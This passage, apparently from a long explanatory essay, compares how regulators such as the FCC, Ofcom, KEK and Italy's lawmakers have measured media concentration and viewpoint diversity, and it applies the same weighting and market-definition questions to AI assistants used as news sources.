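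This affected every merger, including those that involved no online business. Without the internet in the index, the weights of the other media would each have been a seventh higher. Because the index squares each owner's share, a merger among those media would have added 31% more points. The television station and the daily in the invented town would have added 178 points instead of 137.

The best-known example in the case came from these equal shares. New York had 23 television stations, so each received 4.3% of the television weight. This meant that the Dutchess Community College station counted for 1.5% of the whole market, while the New York Times Company, with its daily newspaper and a radio station, counted for 1.4%. The majority wrote that anyone who accepted such an index would have to "abandon both logic and reality". The FCC had called the index "consumer-centric" in a news release,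 but it ignored differences in audience size between outlets in the same medium.

Consumer Reports' *FCC Media Ownership Analysis Fundamentally Flawed* gives a less extreme example from the Tallahassee, Florida, area, where the FCC gave the same weight to a daily that sold just under 10,000 copies and one that sold more than 50,000. Suppose the two dailies in the invented town sell 10,000 and 50,000 copies. If the FCC had weighted them by circulation, the television station's purchase of the small paper would add 46 points to the index, and its purchase of the large one would add 228. Under the actual method, either purchase adds 137.

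The majority also found that the equal shares contradicted the FCC's own reasoning. The FCC had weighted the media by use because it saw no reason to think they were equally important. It had preferred the HHI to a count of voices for the same reason. But when the shares are equal and each owner has one outlet, the HHI depends only on the number of outlets, so the FCC had largely returned to the count it had rejected.

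Goldfarb (2005), in *FCC Media Ownership Rules*, explained to the US Congress that assuming equal shares gives the lowest possible estimate of concentration for a given number of competitors, because equal shares minimize the sum of squares. An owner of several tiny outlets is an exception, since equal shares make it look larger than it is. The FCC had claimed that its assumptions were the most conservative available, so that the index would, if anything, understate diversity.

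The FCC concluded that most local markets were healthy and diverse. Natascha Just contrasts this with calculations by the media economist Eli Noam, who found that local media markets in the United States were still highly concentrated, although less so than twenty years before. Noam also included mobile phone networks, so the weights cannot explain the whole difference between the two findings.

The same assumption undermined the FCC's separate limits on radio ownership, which it expected to leave most markets with at least five competitors of equal size. Fargo, North Dakota, had only four owners, with 50.8%, 40.2%, 7.0% and 2.0% of the local market. These shares give an HHI of about 4,250, equivalent to 2.35 equal owners, compared with 2,500 for four equal owners.

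Finally, the FCC had not followed its own scores. In markets with five television stations, it let a newspaper combine with one television station and half the permitted number of radio stations, which added 393 points on average, but did not let a newspaper combine with two television stations, which added 376. The permitted combination also scored higher in markets with seven or eight stations, though not in those with six. The majority found no adequate explanation for this and advised the FCC to let the public comment on any new index before using it, since outsiders might have noticed some of these problems.

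### The case for equal weights

The FCC had considered audience size but left it out because it wanted to measure the risk that a viewpoint would be unable to reach the public at all. That risk depends on how many independent owners could carry the viewpoint. Audiences also change. If a shopping channel added a local news programme, its earlier audience would not predict its later influence.

Weighting outlets by use would also have required the FCC to decide what counts as news. Some people buy a daily newspaper for the comics and classified advertisements, and a television station's viewers may watch it for films and sport. The FCC feared that sorting programmes into news and other material could raise constitutional problems. The majority replied that Nielsen had avoided this difficulty by asking people where they got their local news, and that the FCC could do the same for individual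 outlets.

The economist Bruce Owen, whose statement Fox had submitted to the FCC, gave a more principled defence. Audience shares measure which sources people already prefer. If a regulator uses them as weights, a newspaper that wins readers with better arguments makes the market look less diverse, even though nobody has lost access to any source. A small dissenting paper hardly counts, even though anyone can buy it. Owen thought that the FCC had no business regulating the popularity of ideas and should ask only whether people could get them: "It is availability and not usage of alternatives that should count". Weights based on audience also give the least importance to new and unpopular ideas, which may matter most in the future.

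On this view, the result for the college station is not absurd. Anyone in its area could watch it, and if the large media companies in New York suppressed a story, the station could still broadcast it.

Chief Judge Anthony Scirica quoted Owen at length in his dissent from the Third Circuit's decision. He explained why the FCC might reasonably weight media by use but give equal weight to the outlets within each medium. People who rely on television for local news can easily change channels but are unlikely to switch to a newspaper, so a medium's share stays fairly stable while its outlets' shares can shift. A radio station, for example, becomes more important to public debate when it switches from rock music to news. Two television networks that started in 1995, UPN and WB, were already competing with the four largest. The merger guidelines of the time also assigned equal shares to companies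 that were equally likely to win future sales.

Scirica thought the FCC had also explained why it departed from the scores. When a newspaper buys its first television station, the two can share reporters and produce more local news. A second station adds less, so the FCC could prohibit that purchase with little loss to the public. Scirica also thought the index was only one of the FCC's considerations. The majority answered that the FCC had never identified any other consideration that shaped the limits, and that the FCC's argument about the second station did not explain why it had allowed the combination with so many radio stations.

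The underlying disagreement was about what a court can demand of a regulator. The Supreme Court had called diversity an elusive concept in 1978, and Scirica did not think the FCC could measure it the way another agency measures pollution. The FCC had tried to give a quantitative basis to a rule it had not fundamentally changed for nearly thirty years. It was due to review the index again within a few years and could have corrected the weights then. Judges who rejected every imperfect measure would be taking over decisions that belonged to Congress and the FCC.

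Scirica's distinction between changing media and changing channels is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. But it assumes that outlets often change how much news they carry, and the majority wanted evidence of that. Scirica could point to radio stations that had changed format, but that is a weak reason to treat every shopping channel as already being a news source.

Owen's argument is harder to dismiss, but it supports a different index from the one the FCC built. If only availability matters, the FCC could have just counted independent owners and had no reason to give television four times the weight of weekly newspapers. If audiences matter, as the majority assumed, the FCC should also have weighted outlets by audience within each medium. Owen's method measures what residents could find by looking, while weighting by audience measures what they mostly hear, and a town can do well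 on one and badly on the other.

### What happened to the index

The FCC did not repair the index. Goldfarb thought that some of the repairs were feasible, such as treating cable and the internet alike and using actual market shares. It would have been harder to set fixed limits on the number of outlets and have those limits agree with the index in towns with very different media. The FCC could instead have applied the index to each merger and blocked, for example, those that raised the score by more than 400 points. But it would have needed evidence for the threshold. Antitrust agencies chose theirs after many years of reviewing mergers, and nobody had a comparable record for viewpoints. Michael Powell, then the FCC's chairman, said after the ruling, "It may not be possible to line-draw".

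The 2003 limits never took effect. Under the rule it adopted in December 2007, the FCC presumed that certain combinations were in the public interest in the 20 largest markets, according to a later edition of Goldfarb's Congressional Research Service report, *FCC Media Ownership Rules*. Just explains that a newspaper in those markets could own one television or radio station. Regulators can identify those markets by size, without deciding how much a newspaper matters compared with a radio station.

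The litigation continued until 2021, when the Supreme Court unanimously held that the FCC had acted reasonably in repealing or modifying three of its ownership rules. The decision did not restore the index. Neither court ruled on how a regulator should weight outlets, because both were reviewing the FCC's reasoning rather than setting policy.

### Equal weights and usage weights for assistants

A researcher who puts a question to ten language models and averages the results gives each model a tenth of the weight. This is the FCC's equal-share assumption, and it is easy to make without noticing because averaging does not require a separate decision about weights.

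Suppose that five assistants have 70%, 15%, 10%, 4% and 1% of use. With equal weights, the HHI is 2,000 and the effective number of assistants is 5. With usage weights, the HHI is 5,242 and the effective number is 1.9. Equal weights also obscure which mergers matter, because a merger between any two of the five would raise the HHI by 800 points. With usage weights, a merger of the two smallest would raise it by only 8 points, while a merger of the two largest would raise it by 2,100.

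The weights also affect the measured variety of answers. Suppose the leading assistant opposes a rent cap in 95% of its answers, and each of the other four opposes it in half. A simple average across the five assistants shows 59% of answers opposing the cap, which looks like a fairly even debate. Weighting by use raises that figure to about 82% and lowers the effective number of positions from 1.94 to 1.43, where 2 means an even split.

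Weighting assistants equally understates how concentrated the market is, but it can make answers look either more or less varied than the ones users see. Suppose the leading assistant gives 70% of all answers and typically mentions four viewpoints, while the other four assistants mention two each. The average over assistants is 2.4 viewpoints, but the average over the answers people receive is 3.4.

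The FCC's step of adding up each owner's shares before squaring them is worth copying. If a study gives equal weight to three models from one developer and one each from two others, the first developer has 60% of the total. Treating the five models as independent gives an HHI of 2,000, while adding up their shares by developer gives 4,400. A company may also sell an assistant under its own name that runs on another developer's model. Counting that assistant as fully independent could repeat the FCC's mistake with newspapers' websites, although different instructions or search tools may make its answers differ somewhat from those of the developer's own assistant.

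Weighting by usage requires data that researchers may not have, but the leading assistant's share is often enough for a good estimate. If the leading assistant has 70% and four others share the rest, the effective number is highest, at 1.95, when those four are equal. It is lowest, at 1.72, when one of them has almost all of the remaining 30%. The range is narrow because the largest share dominates the sum of squares, and the true figure in the example, 1.91, falls within it.

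The kind of use that the shares describe also matters. The FCC's point about people who buy a newspaper for the comics applies to people who use an assistant only to write code. An assistant with 70% of all conversations might have only 40% of all conversations about politics, and the 40% would then be the relevant share. How researchers ask about use could also matter more than it did in 2003. In the Reuters Institute's international survey, far more people used chatbots for news each week than called AI their main source. Weights based on any use would therefore make assistants look far more important than weights based on main sources would. This is one reason regulators have looked for better survey measures of influence.

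### When equal weights are right

Equal weights are the natural choice for a study of how developers make models. If a researcher wants to know whether a training method makes answers more alike, a model with 70% of users provides no more evidence than one with 1%, and weighting by use would let a single model determine most of the result. The researcher still has to account for closely related models. Five versions from one developer may share training data and methods, so they are not five independent tests.

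Owen's argument also applies to assistants if the question is what a determined user could find. The researcher should then pool the answers and list every position that at least one assistant presents, because an average would hide a position that only one of them gives. The pool should include only assistants that people can access. The FCC defended its equal shares partly by assuming that all the stations in a market covered roughly the same area. An assistant that is free to everyone has wider coverage than a model that requires an expensive subscription or that only programmers can use.

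Scirica's point about changing audiences may be another reason to use equal weights. If users switch assistants easily, today's shares may be a poor guide to next year's, and equal weights could be a reasonable guess about the future. A researcher who makes this argument needs evidence that people do switch, just as the majority wanted evidence that stations change their programming. Frequent releases of new models are not enough evidence, because people may keep using the assistant they know.

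Where usage data exist, a study can report both results. In the rent example, 59% of answers oppose the cap when each assistant counts equally, and about 82% do when assistants are weighted by use. A tenant choosing an assistant might want the first figure, but a regulator worried about the effect on a local vote would need the second.

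## Measuring influence over audiences

The FCC gave television more weight than newspapers, but ignored how many people used any particular station or paper. Ofcom, the British regulator, asks people which news sources they use and how often, then looks for signs of how much those sources matter to them.

Ofcom uses the answers mainly to advise on mergers. A British minister can intervene in a media merger on public interest grounds. Ofcom then reports on whether the merger threatens plurality, and the minister decides whether to refer the merger to the Competition and Markets Authority for a full investigation.

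### The four parts of Ofcom's framework

Ofcom's *Measurement framework for media plurality* (2015) sets out two aims for plurality. The first is that people have access to a wide range of viewpoints and use them, and the second is that no single owner has too much influence over public opinion and politics. Ofcom collects four kinds of evidence on whether these aims are met.

Availability is the number of providers that people could use. Ofcom considers it relevant but weak evidence on its own, because it doesn't measure whether anyone watches or reads them. Consumption covers how many people each source reaches, its share of all news use, and how many sources each person uses. Ofcom considers consumption the most useful starting point.

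Impact is the effect of a source on people's opinions. Ofcom can't observe this directly, so it asks users how important the source is to them personally, whether they find it impartial, reliable and trustworthy, and whether it helps them make up their minds. Context covers what Ofcom can't express as a number, such as an owner's control over editors, the range of voices within a company, and the rule that broadcasters, unlike newspapers, must report news with due impartiality.

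Ofcom's draft also included the HHI. The BBC pointed out that Ofcom had earlier expressed doubts about using the index across different media, and Ofcom dropped it from the final version. It decided that looking directly at the market shares was simpler and "less mechanistic".

### Share of references and share of attention

To compare newspapers with television channels, Ofcom asks a sample of adults which sources they use for news and how often. Each reported use is a reference, and a source's share of references is its share of all reported uses. The industry's own audience figures don't allow this comparison because each medium counts its audience differently.

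In 2022 Ofcom proposed a second measure, share of attention, in *Measuring media plurality*, an annex to its discussion paper *Media plurality and online news*. It comes from the same survey data but starts with each person's own mix of sources:

Share of references = Σᵢ fᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σₖ fᵢₖ

Share of attention = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢⱼ / Σₖ fᵢₖ)

Here fᵢⱼ is how often person i uses source j, the sum over k covers all the sources person i uses, and N is the number of people.

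In Ofcom's example, Person A uses the BBC and ITV once a week each, and Person B uses only ITV, once a week. ITV has two of the three references, or 67%. But it has half of Person A's attention and all of Person B's, so its share of attention is the average of 50% and 100%, which is 75%.

The gap widens when people differ more in how much news they follow. The second and third rows below change only Person A's habits.

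| Person A's weekly use (Person B uses ITV once) | ITV's share of references | ITV's share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| BBC once, ITV once | 67% | 75% |
| BBC ten times, ITV ten times | 52% | 75% |
| Ten sources once each, including ITV | 18% | 55% |

In the last row, ITV looks like a minor source by share of references, although it is Person B's only source. Share of references is in effect an average weighted towards heavy news users, while share of attention gives each person the same weight. Ofcom would use share of references to estimate a source's part in total news consumption, and share of attention to estimate its potential influence over individuals, particular groups and society as a whole. Share of attention seems closer to what matters in an election, where heavy and occasional news users have one vote each.

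Share of attention also doesn't measure how much news influences a person's opinions. Someone who glances at only one headline a week gives its source 100% of their news attention, yet may form most of their opinions by talking to friends. People who use no news source have no attention to divide, so the average excludes them.

### Worst-case reasoning about media power

Ofcom took its share of attention measure from a model by the economist Andrea Prat, who defined media power as the ability to change how people vote. Estimates of how strongly a given newspaper sways its readers differ widely, so Prat looked for an upper limit by asking how much influence an owner could have in the worst case, where the owner is willing to slant everything it publishes and the audience does not allow for the slant. In that case, the owner's influence depends on its share of each person's attention.

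A simplified version of the argument shows how a share becomes a number of votes. Suppose honest reporting would favour candidate Jones in 60% of stories and candidate Smith in 40%, and that each voter's chance of choosing a candidate equals the fraction of stories they see in that candidate's favour. Smith would lose by 20 points. Now an owner with a share of attention *a* makes all its outlets favour Smith all the time. Smith's vote becomes

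a + 0.4 × (1 − a)

which reaches 50% when *a* is one sixth. More generally, the largest margin the owner can overturn is a/(1 − a). An owner with 5% of attention could reverse a defeat of about 5 points, one with 20% could reverse a defeat of 25 points, and one with half of all attention could reverse any result.

No real owner has this much power, because readers discount known bias and rivals expose false stories. The calculation is therefore more useful for ruling out a threat than for establishing one. There is no need to settle how persuasive newspapers are if even the worst case is harmless, but an alarming result requires further research into whether the owner is willing to use that power and whether the audience would follow.

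The average also doesn't show how attention is spread. An owner has a 30% share if it has all the attention of 30% of the public, or if it has 30% of everyone's attention. If people go along with the majority of what they hear, the owner in the first case can win over at most 30% of voters. In the second case, it can win over nobody when the other sources clearly agree in opposing it, but might win over almost everyone when they are evenly split. Ofcom suggests using the same data to identify people who give one source most or all of their attention, which would distinguish these two cases.

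### The Daily Mail and the i

In November 2019 Daily Mail and General Trust (DMGT) bought the *i*, a small non-partisan daily, for £49.6 million. DMGT already owned the *Daily Mail*, the *Mail on Sunday* and the free paper *Metro*. The minister asked Ofcom whether the purchase would leave a sufficient plurality of views in newspapers. Ofcom's *Public interest test on the completed acquisition* (2020) is a good example of the framework in use.

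DMGT's purchase of the *i* reduced the number of national newspaper groups from seven to six. DMGT was already the largest, and its weekly readership in print and online rose from 13.2 million to 14.6 million, or 28% of adults in Great Britain. But its share of references across all media rose only from 3.57% to 3.63%, which would have added less than half a point to the HHI. Ofcom saw no meaningful reduction in plurality, partly because readers of the *i* typically used many other sources.

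The *i* newspaper looked much larger in one survey than in the other. About 4.9% of British adults read it in print or online in a given week, according to a readership survey, but it had only 0.06% of references in the other survey. Some of the gap is expected, since people divide their references among many sources and use some of them far more often than a newspaper. The two surveys also used different questions. Still, a company could quote the higher figure to advertisers and the lower one to a regulator.

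Low shares are also less reassuring in Prat's worst case. If DMGT's share of attention had equalled its share of references, it could have overturned a margin of nearly 4 points, enough to decide a close election. The purchase would have increased that margin by less than a tenth of a point, so the calculation supports Ofcom's answer about the merger but does not show whether DMGT already had too much influence.

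Ofcom then looked at internal plurality. The family trust of DMGT's chairman, Lord Rothermere, controlled all the voting shares, and he appointed the editors. The editors said they made their decisions without interference. Ofcom gave more weight to the commercial argument that DMGT would lose money by turning the *i* into a second *Daily Mail*. Half the readers of the *i* belonged to the highest socio-economic group, compared with 26% of *Daily Mail* readers, and the paper promoted itself as neutral. The minister accepted Ofcom's view on plurality, according to the News Media Association's *Culture Secretary Clears DMGT Acquisition Of The i*.

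The commercial argument is plausible but depends on the market staying as it was. An owner who values political influence over profit could decide differently, and a survey taken before a merger can't detect that.

### Does a basket of indicators hide power?

Justin Schlosberg, a media scholar at Birkbeck, University of London, argues that Ofcom's growing "basket of measures" makes intervention harder. A regulator with many indicators has to interpret them, and because some will always look healthier than others, a company can point to the reassuring ones. Schlosberg thinks the system therefore favours the owners it should restrain, and he wants clear limits instead of case-by-case judgement.

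Companies and academics had given Ofcom conflicting advice on measuring influence. Ofcom's March 2015 draft reports that the broadcaster Sky wanted a simpler approach based on which voices were available, while Steven Barnett of the University of Westminster thought Ofcom had not done enough to capture the power of news providers over audiences and politicians.

The *i* is a weak test of Schlosberg's charge, because the paper was small by nearly every measure. Ofcom has also reached the opposite conclusion in larger cases. In 2010, when Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation tried to buy the rest of the satellite broadcaster BSkyB, Ofcom used share of references in its review and recommended a full investigation. News Corporation withdrew the bid in 2011. Ofcom had made the same recommendation in 2007, after BSkyB bought 17.9% of ITV. But, as Just recounts, the Competition Commission then found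 no harm to plurality, and the minister made BSkyB sell part of its stake purely on competition grounds. There was no agreed threshold for plurality that could have settled the disagreement between the two bodies.

Ofcom advised against a cap on any company's share of the news market, because a fixed limit could not take account of whether news companies were commercially sustainable. It also wrote that deciding how much plurality is sufficient requires subjective judgement, and left guidance on that to Parliament. Schlosberg is right that this gives ministers a lot of freedom. The number of indicators seems less important than the lack of a rule for combining them. A regulator could keep all four kinds of evidence and still announce in advance that, for example, a certain share of attention will always trigger an investigation.

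### How Germany and Italy combined the media

In 2006 KEK, the German regulator for concentration in broadcasting, reviewed a plan by the newspaper publisher Axel Springer to buy the television group ProSiebenSat.1. German law presumed that a broadcaster with 30% of the national television audience had dominant power over opinion. The threshold fell to 25% if the company was also dominant in a related market, or if its overall influence matched that of a broadcaster with 30%. ProSiebenSat.1 had 22%, but Springer published *Bild*, the country's biggest newspaper.

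KEK therefore converted Springer's other media into equivalent shares of the television audience. It compared each medium with television on suggestiveness, reach and how up to date it was, three criteria drawn from the case law of the Federal Constitutional Court. Television scored highest on suggestiveness because it combines text, sound and moving pictures. As Just describes, KEK counted a share of the daily newspaper market as two thirds of the same share of the television audience. Radio and online activities counted for half, and television programme guides for a seventh.

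Springer's other media added 25 points to the 22 from television. KEK deducted 5 because the broadcaster carried regional and independent programmes, which left a total of 42%, well over the limit. Critics called the conversion arbitrary. It did decide the result, because halving all the weights would have reduced the total to 29.5%.

A company that owned every television channel, daily newspaper, radio station, website and programme guide in Germany would score about 280% on this scale, so Springer's 42 points were about 15% of the total, not a 42% share. KEK could reply that the law asked it to find a television company with equivalent influence, rather than to calculate a share of all influence. It would then have to justify applying the 30% limit, which was designed for television alone, to a score that other media can raise.

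German courts later ruled that the regulators should not have blocked the purchase, and the Federal Administrative Court confirmed this in 2014. The Interstate Media Treaty, which replaced the old broadcasting treaty in 2020, kept the audience-share model and its thresholds of 30% and 25%. Television audiences remained the starting point even as more people got their news online.

Italy had the opposite problem. Its 2004 communications law, the Legge Gasparri, placed radio, television, cinema, the press, advertising and the internet in one market called the "integrated system of communications", and barred any company from having more than 20% of it. This limit could let a company grow larger than the earlier 30% limit had, because it applied to a larger market. For example, 30% of a market worth €10 billion is €3 billion, while 20% of one worth €25 billion is €5 billion.

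Critics said the law would mainly benefit the media companies of Silvio Berlusconi, who was prime minister at the time. The jurist Sabino Cassese estimated that they could grow from about €4 billion to €5–6.4 billion. If that range reflects the 20% limit, the market was worth €25–32 billion. President Ciampi sent the law back to parliament before it passed. Critics also cited a 1994 ruling by Italy's Constitutional Court that pluralism had to exist within each medium, which a single limit across all of them could not guarantee.

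Ofcom's share of references has some of the same weakness as the Italian market. DMGT had 3.63% of references in 2019, but the UK government (2026) put its share of the daily national print newspaper market at 50.62% in a letter. The two figures cover different years and measure different things, but most of the gap comes from the choice of market. The campaign group Media Reform Coalition (2026) calculated that DMGT would have 48.29% of national newspaper circulation if it also bought the *Telegraph*. That is lower than the government's figure even though it includes another newspaper, so the two must have defined the market differently.

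Even the most popular AI assistant might look negligible if the market is defined as all the ways people get information, but like a monopoly if it is defined as conversations with AI assistants. Someone measuring influence over news should use the wider market when people combine assistants with other sources, and look separately at people who don't. For those people, share of attention is a better measure than either market share.

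### The British rules now

The British test has broadened in one respect. When a Gulf-backed investment group tried to buy the *Telegraph* in 2023, the law defined newspapers as print only, so Ofcom could assess only the print editions, even though the website carried much the same articles. When the minister intervened in DMGT's bid for the *Telegraph* in February 2026, the statement to the UK Parliament referred to plurality of views in "news media". Ofcom sent the minister its report on the bid that April (Ofcom, *Public interest test on the potential merger situation*, 2023, updated 2026), but Axel Springer bought the *Telegraph* instead (Tobitt, *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal*, 2026).

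The minister has since intervened in Sky's planned purchase of ITV's media and entertainment business, again citing plurality, according to Telecompaper's *Sky, ITV merger referred for public interest, competition investigation*. The test still applies only to mergers and has no numerical threshold. An assistant that gained half of the public's attention by attracting users rather than buying companies would not trigger it. Ofcom noticed this gap in 2010 and suggested a more fundamental review of the rules. In 2012 it recommended reviewing plurality every four or five years, even without a merger.

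The UK government's consultation paper *Watch this space* (2026) meanwhile takes a different approach to online news, proposing to explore a law that would make social media platforms give prominence to news from public service broadcasters. Such a law could put trusted reporting in front of more people without anyone having to measure who influences whom. The UK Parliament's *The future of news*, from a House of Lords committee, is closer to the present question because it recommended that Ofcom's plurality rules take account of technology firms' growing ability to produce news content themselves.

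### What people remember

All of Ofcom's shares depend on people's memory. People forget sources, especially ones they use briefly several times a day, and they are poor at estimating how long they spend on each. Ofcom therefore asks how often they use each source, so a half-hour bulletin and a ten-second look at a headline can each count as one use.

Ofcom can check some survey answers against a panel of people who let software record their visits to websites and apps. More people visited news websites than said so in surveys. The error probably varies by source, since Reuters Institute research cited by Ofcom found that people are more likely to remember the brand behind a story when it comes from their main source of news. Surveys may therefore exaggerate the importance of familiar outlets.

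In its 2015 draft, Ofcom defended the survey by arguing that the sources people consciously remember are probably the ones that matter most to them. This is reasonable for a newspaper someone chooses every morning, but less convincing for influence people don't notice. Ofcom acknowledged in the *i* case that people may not always know whether or how a source affects them.

### Who gets the credit for a BBC story on Apple News?

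Relying on people's memory is a bigger problem because people and regulators don't agree on what to remember. For example, someone who reads a BBC article on Apple News, an app that collects stories from many publishers, may name the BBC, Apple News or both, since Ofcom's survey lists both as possible sources.

If someone who reads a BBC article on Apple News names only Apple News as the source, Ofcom underestimates how much BBC news people consume. If they name only the BBC, Ofcom underestimates Apple's influence over what people see. If they name both, Ofcom counts one article twice.

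Crediting both the publisher and the aggregator also changes other publishers' shares. Suppose a reader sees ten BBC articles a week on Apple News and ten *Guardian* articles on the *Guardian*'s own site. The *Guardian* has half of the references if only the BBC or only Apple is credited for the BBC articles, but a third if both are. Crediting both also raises the effective number of sources from two to three, although the reader has seen the same articles.

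Schlosberg gives a similar example. One person visits the *Guardian* and MailOnline directly and names them as sources. Another reads the same stories through Yahoo, Google News and Facebook, and names those. A survey would count five sources, although all the stories came from two newsrooms. This problem may also affect one of Ofcom's more encouraging findings. In 2014, people who reached news through intermediaries such as search engines and social media used 6.1 sources on average, compared with 4.3 for other users of online news. Ofcom warned that the first group might be more interested in news. If the intermediaries themselves were counted as sources, that also explains part of the difference.

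Crediting only the publisher would be wrong too, because intermediaries affect what people read. In eye-tracking research commissioned by Ofcom, people were about 4.5 times as likely to look at news at the top of a social media feed as at the bottom, and seven times as likely to remember it (Research Live, *Ofcom studies highlight impact of online intermediaries on what news people see*).

Ofcom's most thorough proposal was to ask people separately whose journalism they read, watch or hear, wherever they find it, and which platforms they use to get to it. A BBC article read on Apple News would count for the BBC in the first set of shares and for Apple News in the second, and Ofcom would stop ranking the two against each other. However, the first question is harder to answer. The Reuters Institute found that fewer than half of people could name the news brand behind a story they had reached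 through search or social media. One participant in Ofcom's research remembered reading a story on Facebook but added, "I don't know where it came from". Ofcom also considered keeping the old questions and adding a simple one about how people come across news, which would be easier to answer but would leave the publishers' shares as inaccurate as before.

Tracking software doesn't rely on people's memories, but it has other problems. An analysis that tracked about 13,000 people for one month in 2021 found that 49% of visits to news articles were direct and 28% came through intermediaries. When someone has several tabs open, however, the software can't reliably show whether one site led to the next. It can record how long a person spends on Facebook but not how much of that time goes to news. Recording the whole screen would solve this, but Ofcom considered it too expensive for routine use.

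Counting the article twice is an error when measuring shares of total consumption, because the reader read only one article. It isn't an error when measuring Prat's worst case, because the BBC could slant the article and Apple could bury it, so each has some power over what the reader learns. The total of everyone's potential power can exceed 100% because more than one organization can influence the same article.

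### When an assistant merges several outlets

On Apple News, readers see a BBC article as the BBC wrote it. An assistant with web search may read a BBC report, a *Guardian* analysis and an agency story, and write three paragraphs that none of those outlets published. There is no single article to credit, and the assistant has decided both which outlets to use and what to keep from each.

Ofcom's distinction between retail and wholesale news is useful here. The retail provider is the brand people go to, and the wholesale provider is the company that produces the news. In British commercial radio, for example, Sky News produces bulletins that stations broadcast under their own names. The radio industry objected that stations also make editorial decisions, and Ofcom agreed that the editorial role matters as well as who produces the material.

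In 2015 Ofcom thought many online intermediaries were neither retail nor wholesale providers, because they only helped people find news. An assistant that writes the answer is closer to a retail provider. The outlets whose reporting it uses are its wholesale suppliers, although they may have no contract with it and no say in how it uses their work.

The two levels can give different concentration scores for the same person's news use. Suppose someone gets six of their ten weekly news items from ITV and four from an assistant, which draws equally on three other outlets each time. At retail level, ITV has 60% and the assistant 40%, for an HHI of 5,200. At wholesale level, ITV has 60% and the three outlets have 13.3% each, for an HHI of about 4,130. The person's news use looks more plural at wholesale level, although one company's system selected and worded 40% of it.

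The equal split is also a guess. If 90% of the content in the assistant's answers came from one of the three outlets and 5% from each of the others, the wholesale HHI would be about 4,900. Citations alone can't distinguish this case from an equal split. An answer that the assistant produces from training, without a search, has no identifiable wholesale supplier, so the only defensible choice is to credit it to the assistant.

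The retail figure should come first for a regulator concerned about power over opinion. An assistant's developer can change what all its users hear by changing the model or its instructions, whereas the assistant may leave out a story that a newspaper has slanted. The wholesale figure matters more if the concern is that many apparently separate services rely on the same few newsrooms.

### The usage data a regulator would need

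The regulator would first need to know how many of an assistant's conversations deal with news or disputed public questions. The developer could classify conversations and report totals, which would reveal less about individuals than handing over the text. Someone outside the company would need to check a sample, since the developer could make the assistant look less influential by defining these topics narrowly.

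Averages would also be inadequate. An assistant gets the same number of references from a million people who each ask one political question a month as from ten thousand who each ask a hundred, but the risks are very different. The regulator would need to know how use is distributed across people and how it differs between age groups and regions.

It would help the regulator to know, for each relevant answer, whether the assistant searched the web, which pages it retrieved, which it cited and whether the user opened any of them. The regulator would also need the answers themselves, or a representative sample, because a list of cited outlets does not show what the assistant left out. Ofcom faced a similar limit when it analysed Twitter data, which did not show what content people had viewed.

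Even complete records from a developer would not show an assistant's share of a person's attention. That share is the person's use of the assistant divided by all their news use, and the developer has no record of their use of newspapers, bulletins and rival assistants. A regulator would need a panel of volunteers who share their conversations with several assistants, let software record their other online news use, and answer survey questions about radio, television and print. People willing to do this may differ from those who are not, and anyone who discusses private matters with an assistant has a good reason to refuse.

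## Whether more owners or sources means more viewpoints

A researcher who counts owners or outlets to learn about viewpoints assumes that the number of viewpoints rises and falls with that count. The FCC made this assumption when it wrote that independent ownership of outlets promotes viewpoint diversity. But economists have known since 1952 that a market with fewer owners can offer more variety.

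### Why one owner may offer more than two

In 1952 Peter Steiner published a model of competition between radio stations that applies equally well to television. Suppose 70 viewers want programme A, 30 want programme B, and neither group will watch the other programme. Two rival stations each want the largest audience they can get. If both show A, they get 35 viewers each. A station that switched to B would get only 30, so both keep showing A, and 30 people watch nothing. A company that owned both stations would get 70 viewers by showing A on both, but all 100 by showing A on one and B on the other.

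More owners can also solve the problem. If three rivals all show A, each gets about 23 viewers, so one of them gains by switching to B. The number of owners needed depends on how the audience is split. With a split of 60 to 40, two rivals are enough, because one can get 40 viewers by showing B instead of 30 by sharing the audience for A. With a split of 90 to 10, it takes ten rivals before one gains by showing B.

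Spitzer's *Television Duopoly in Small Markets and Diversity of the Airwaves* applies this reasoning to local news. In the example, 700 viewers want moderate news, 150 want liberal news and 150 want conservative news. Three independent stations all offer moderate news and get about 233 viewers each. If two of them merged, their owner would have about 467 viewers with two moderate bulletins, but 500 with one moderate and one liberal. Spitzer concludes that the FCC should presume that such mergers in small markets are good for diversity. The article grew out of consulting for the National Association of Broadcasters, although Spitzer writes that the association did not pay for it.

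The result weakens if people will accept their second choice. In Steiner's example, if the 30 viewers would rather watch A than nothing, the single owner already reaches everyone with A and has no reason to pay for B. Spitzer found that a merged company might then drop local news on one of its stations.

Steiner's model also counts kinds of programme regardless of who controls them. A company with a liberal and a moderate bulletin could keep a story about its own misconduct out of both. Spitzer assumed that owners care mostly about profit, but accepted that an extreme ideologue who owned both stations might make them favour the same side.

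### Editorials before and after a merger

Theory allows either outcome, so the question needs evidence, but a newspaper's viewpoint is hard to measure. In *Viewpoint Diversity and Media Consolidation*, Ho and Quinn measured it using the editorials that American newspapers regularly publish about Supreme Court decisions. They collected more than 1,600 editorial positions that 25 leading papers took between 1988 and 2004, and recorded whether each paper sided with the majority or the minority of the justices. Because the papers and the justices had taken positions on the same cases, Ho and Quinn could place them on one scale from liberal to conservative. The *New York Times*, for example, came out slightly to the left of Justice Stevens.

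They then followed the newspapers through five mergers and acquisitions. Viewpoints stayed stable in three cases, converged in one and diverged in one. The two that diverged were the *New York Times* and the *Boston Globe*, which swapped places on the scale after the *Times* bought the *Globe*.

This convergence happened in Atlanta after the *Constitution* and the *Journal* merged their editorial boards in 2001. Two years earlier, the *Constitution* had praised a ruling that schools could be liable for discrimination by students, while the *Journal* had complained that it would bring a flood of lawsuits. The merged paper took a position between the two. But Ho and Quinn explain in an article for Stanford Law School that the board members disagreed so sharply that the paper replaced its unsigned editorials with individual columns around 2006, some liberal and some conservative. Atlanta lost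 external pluralism in the merger, but readers of the remaining paper may have met more viewpoints than before.

Five cases are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, and editorials are only a small part of a newspaper. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker made a more basic objection in *Viewpoint Diversity and Media Ownership* (2009), arguing that such findings should be "entirely irrelevant" to ownership policy. Baker wanted many owners because that spreads power over public debate more equally, protects against a demagogue who buys up the press, and favours owners who care about journalism. In his view, a concentration of power can be dangerous even if it has not yet done harm, just as a nuclear plant can be unsafe even if it has not yet failed.

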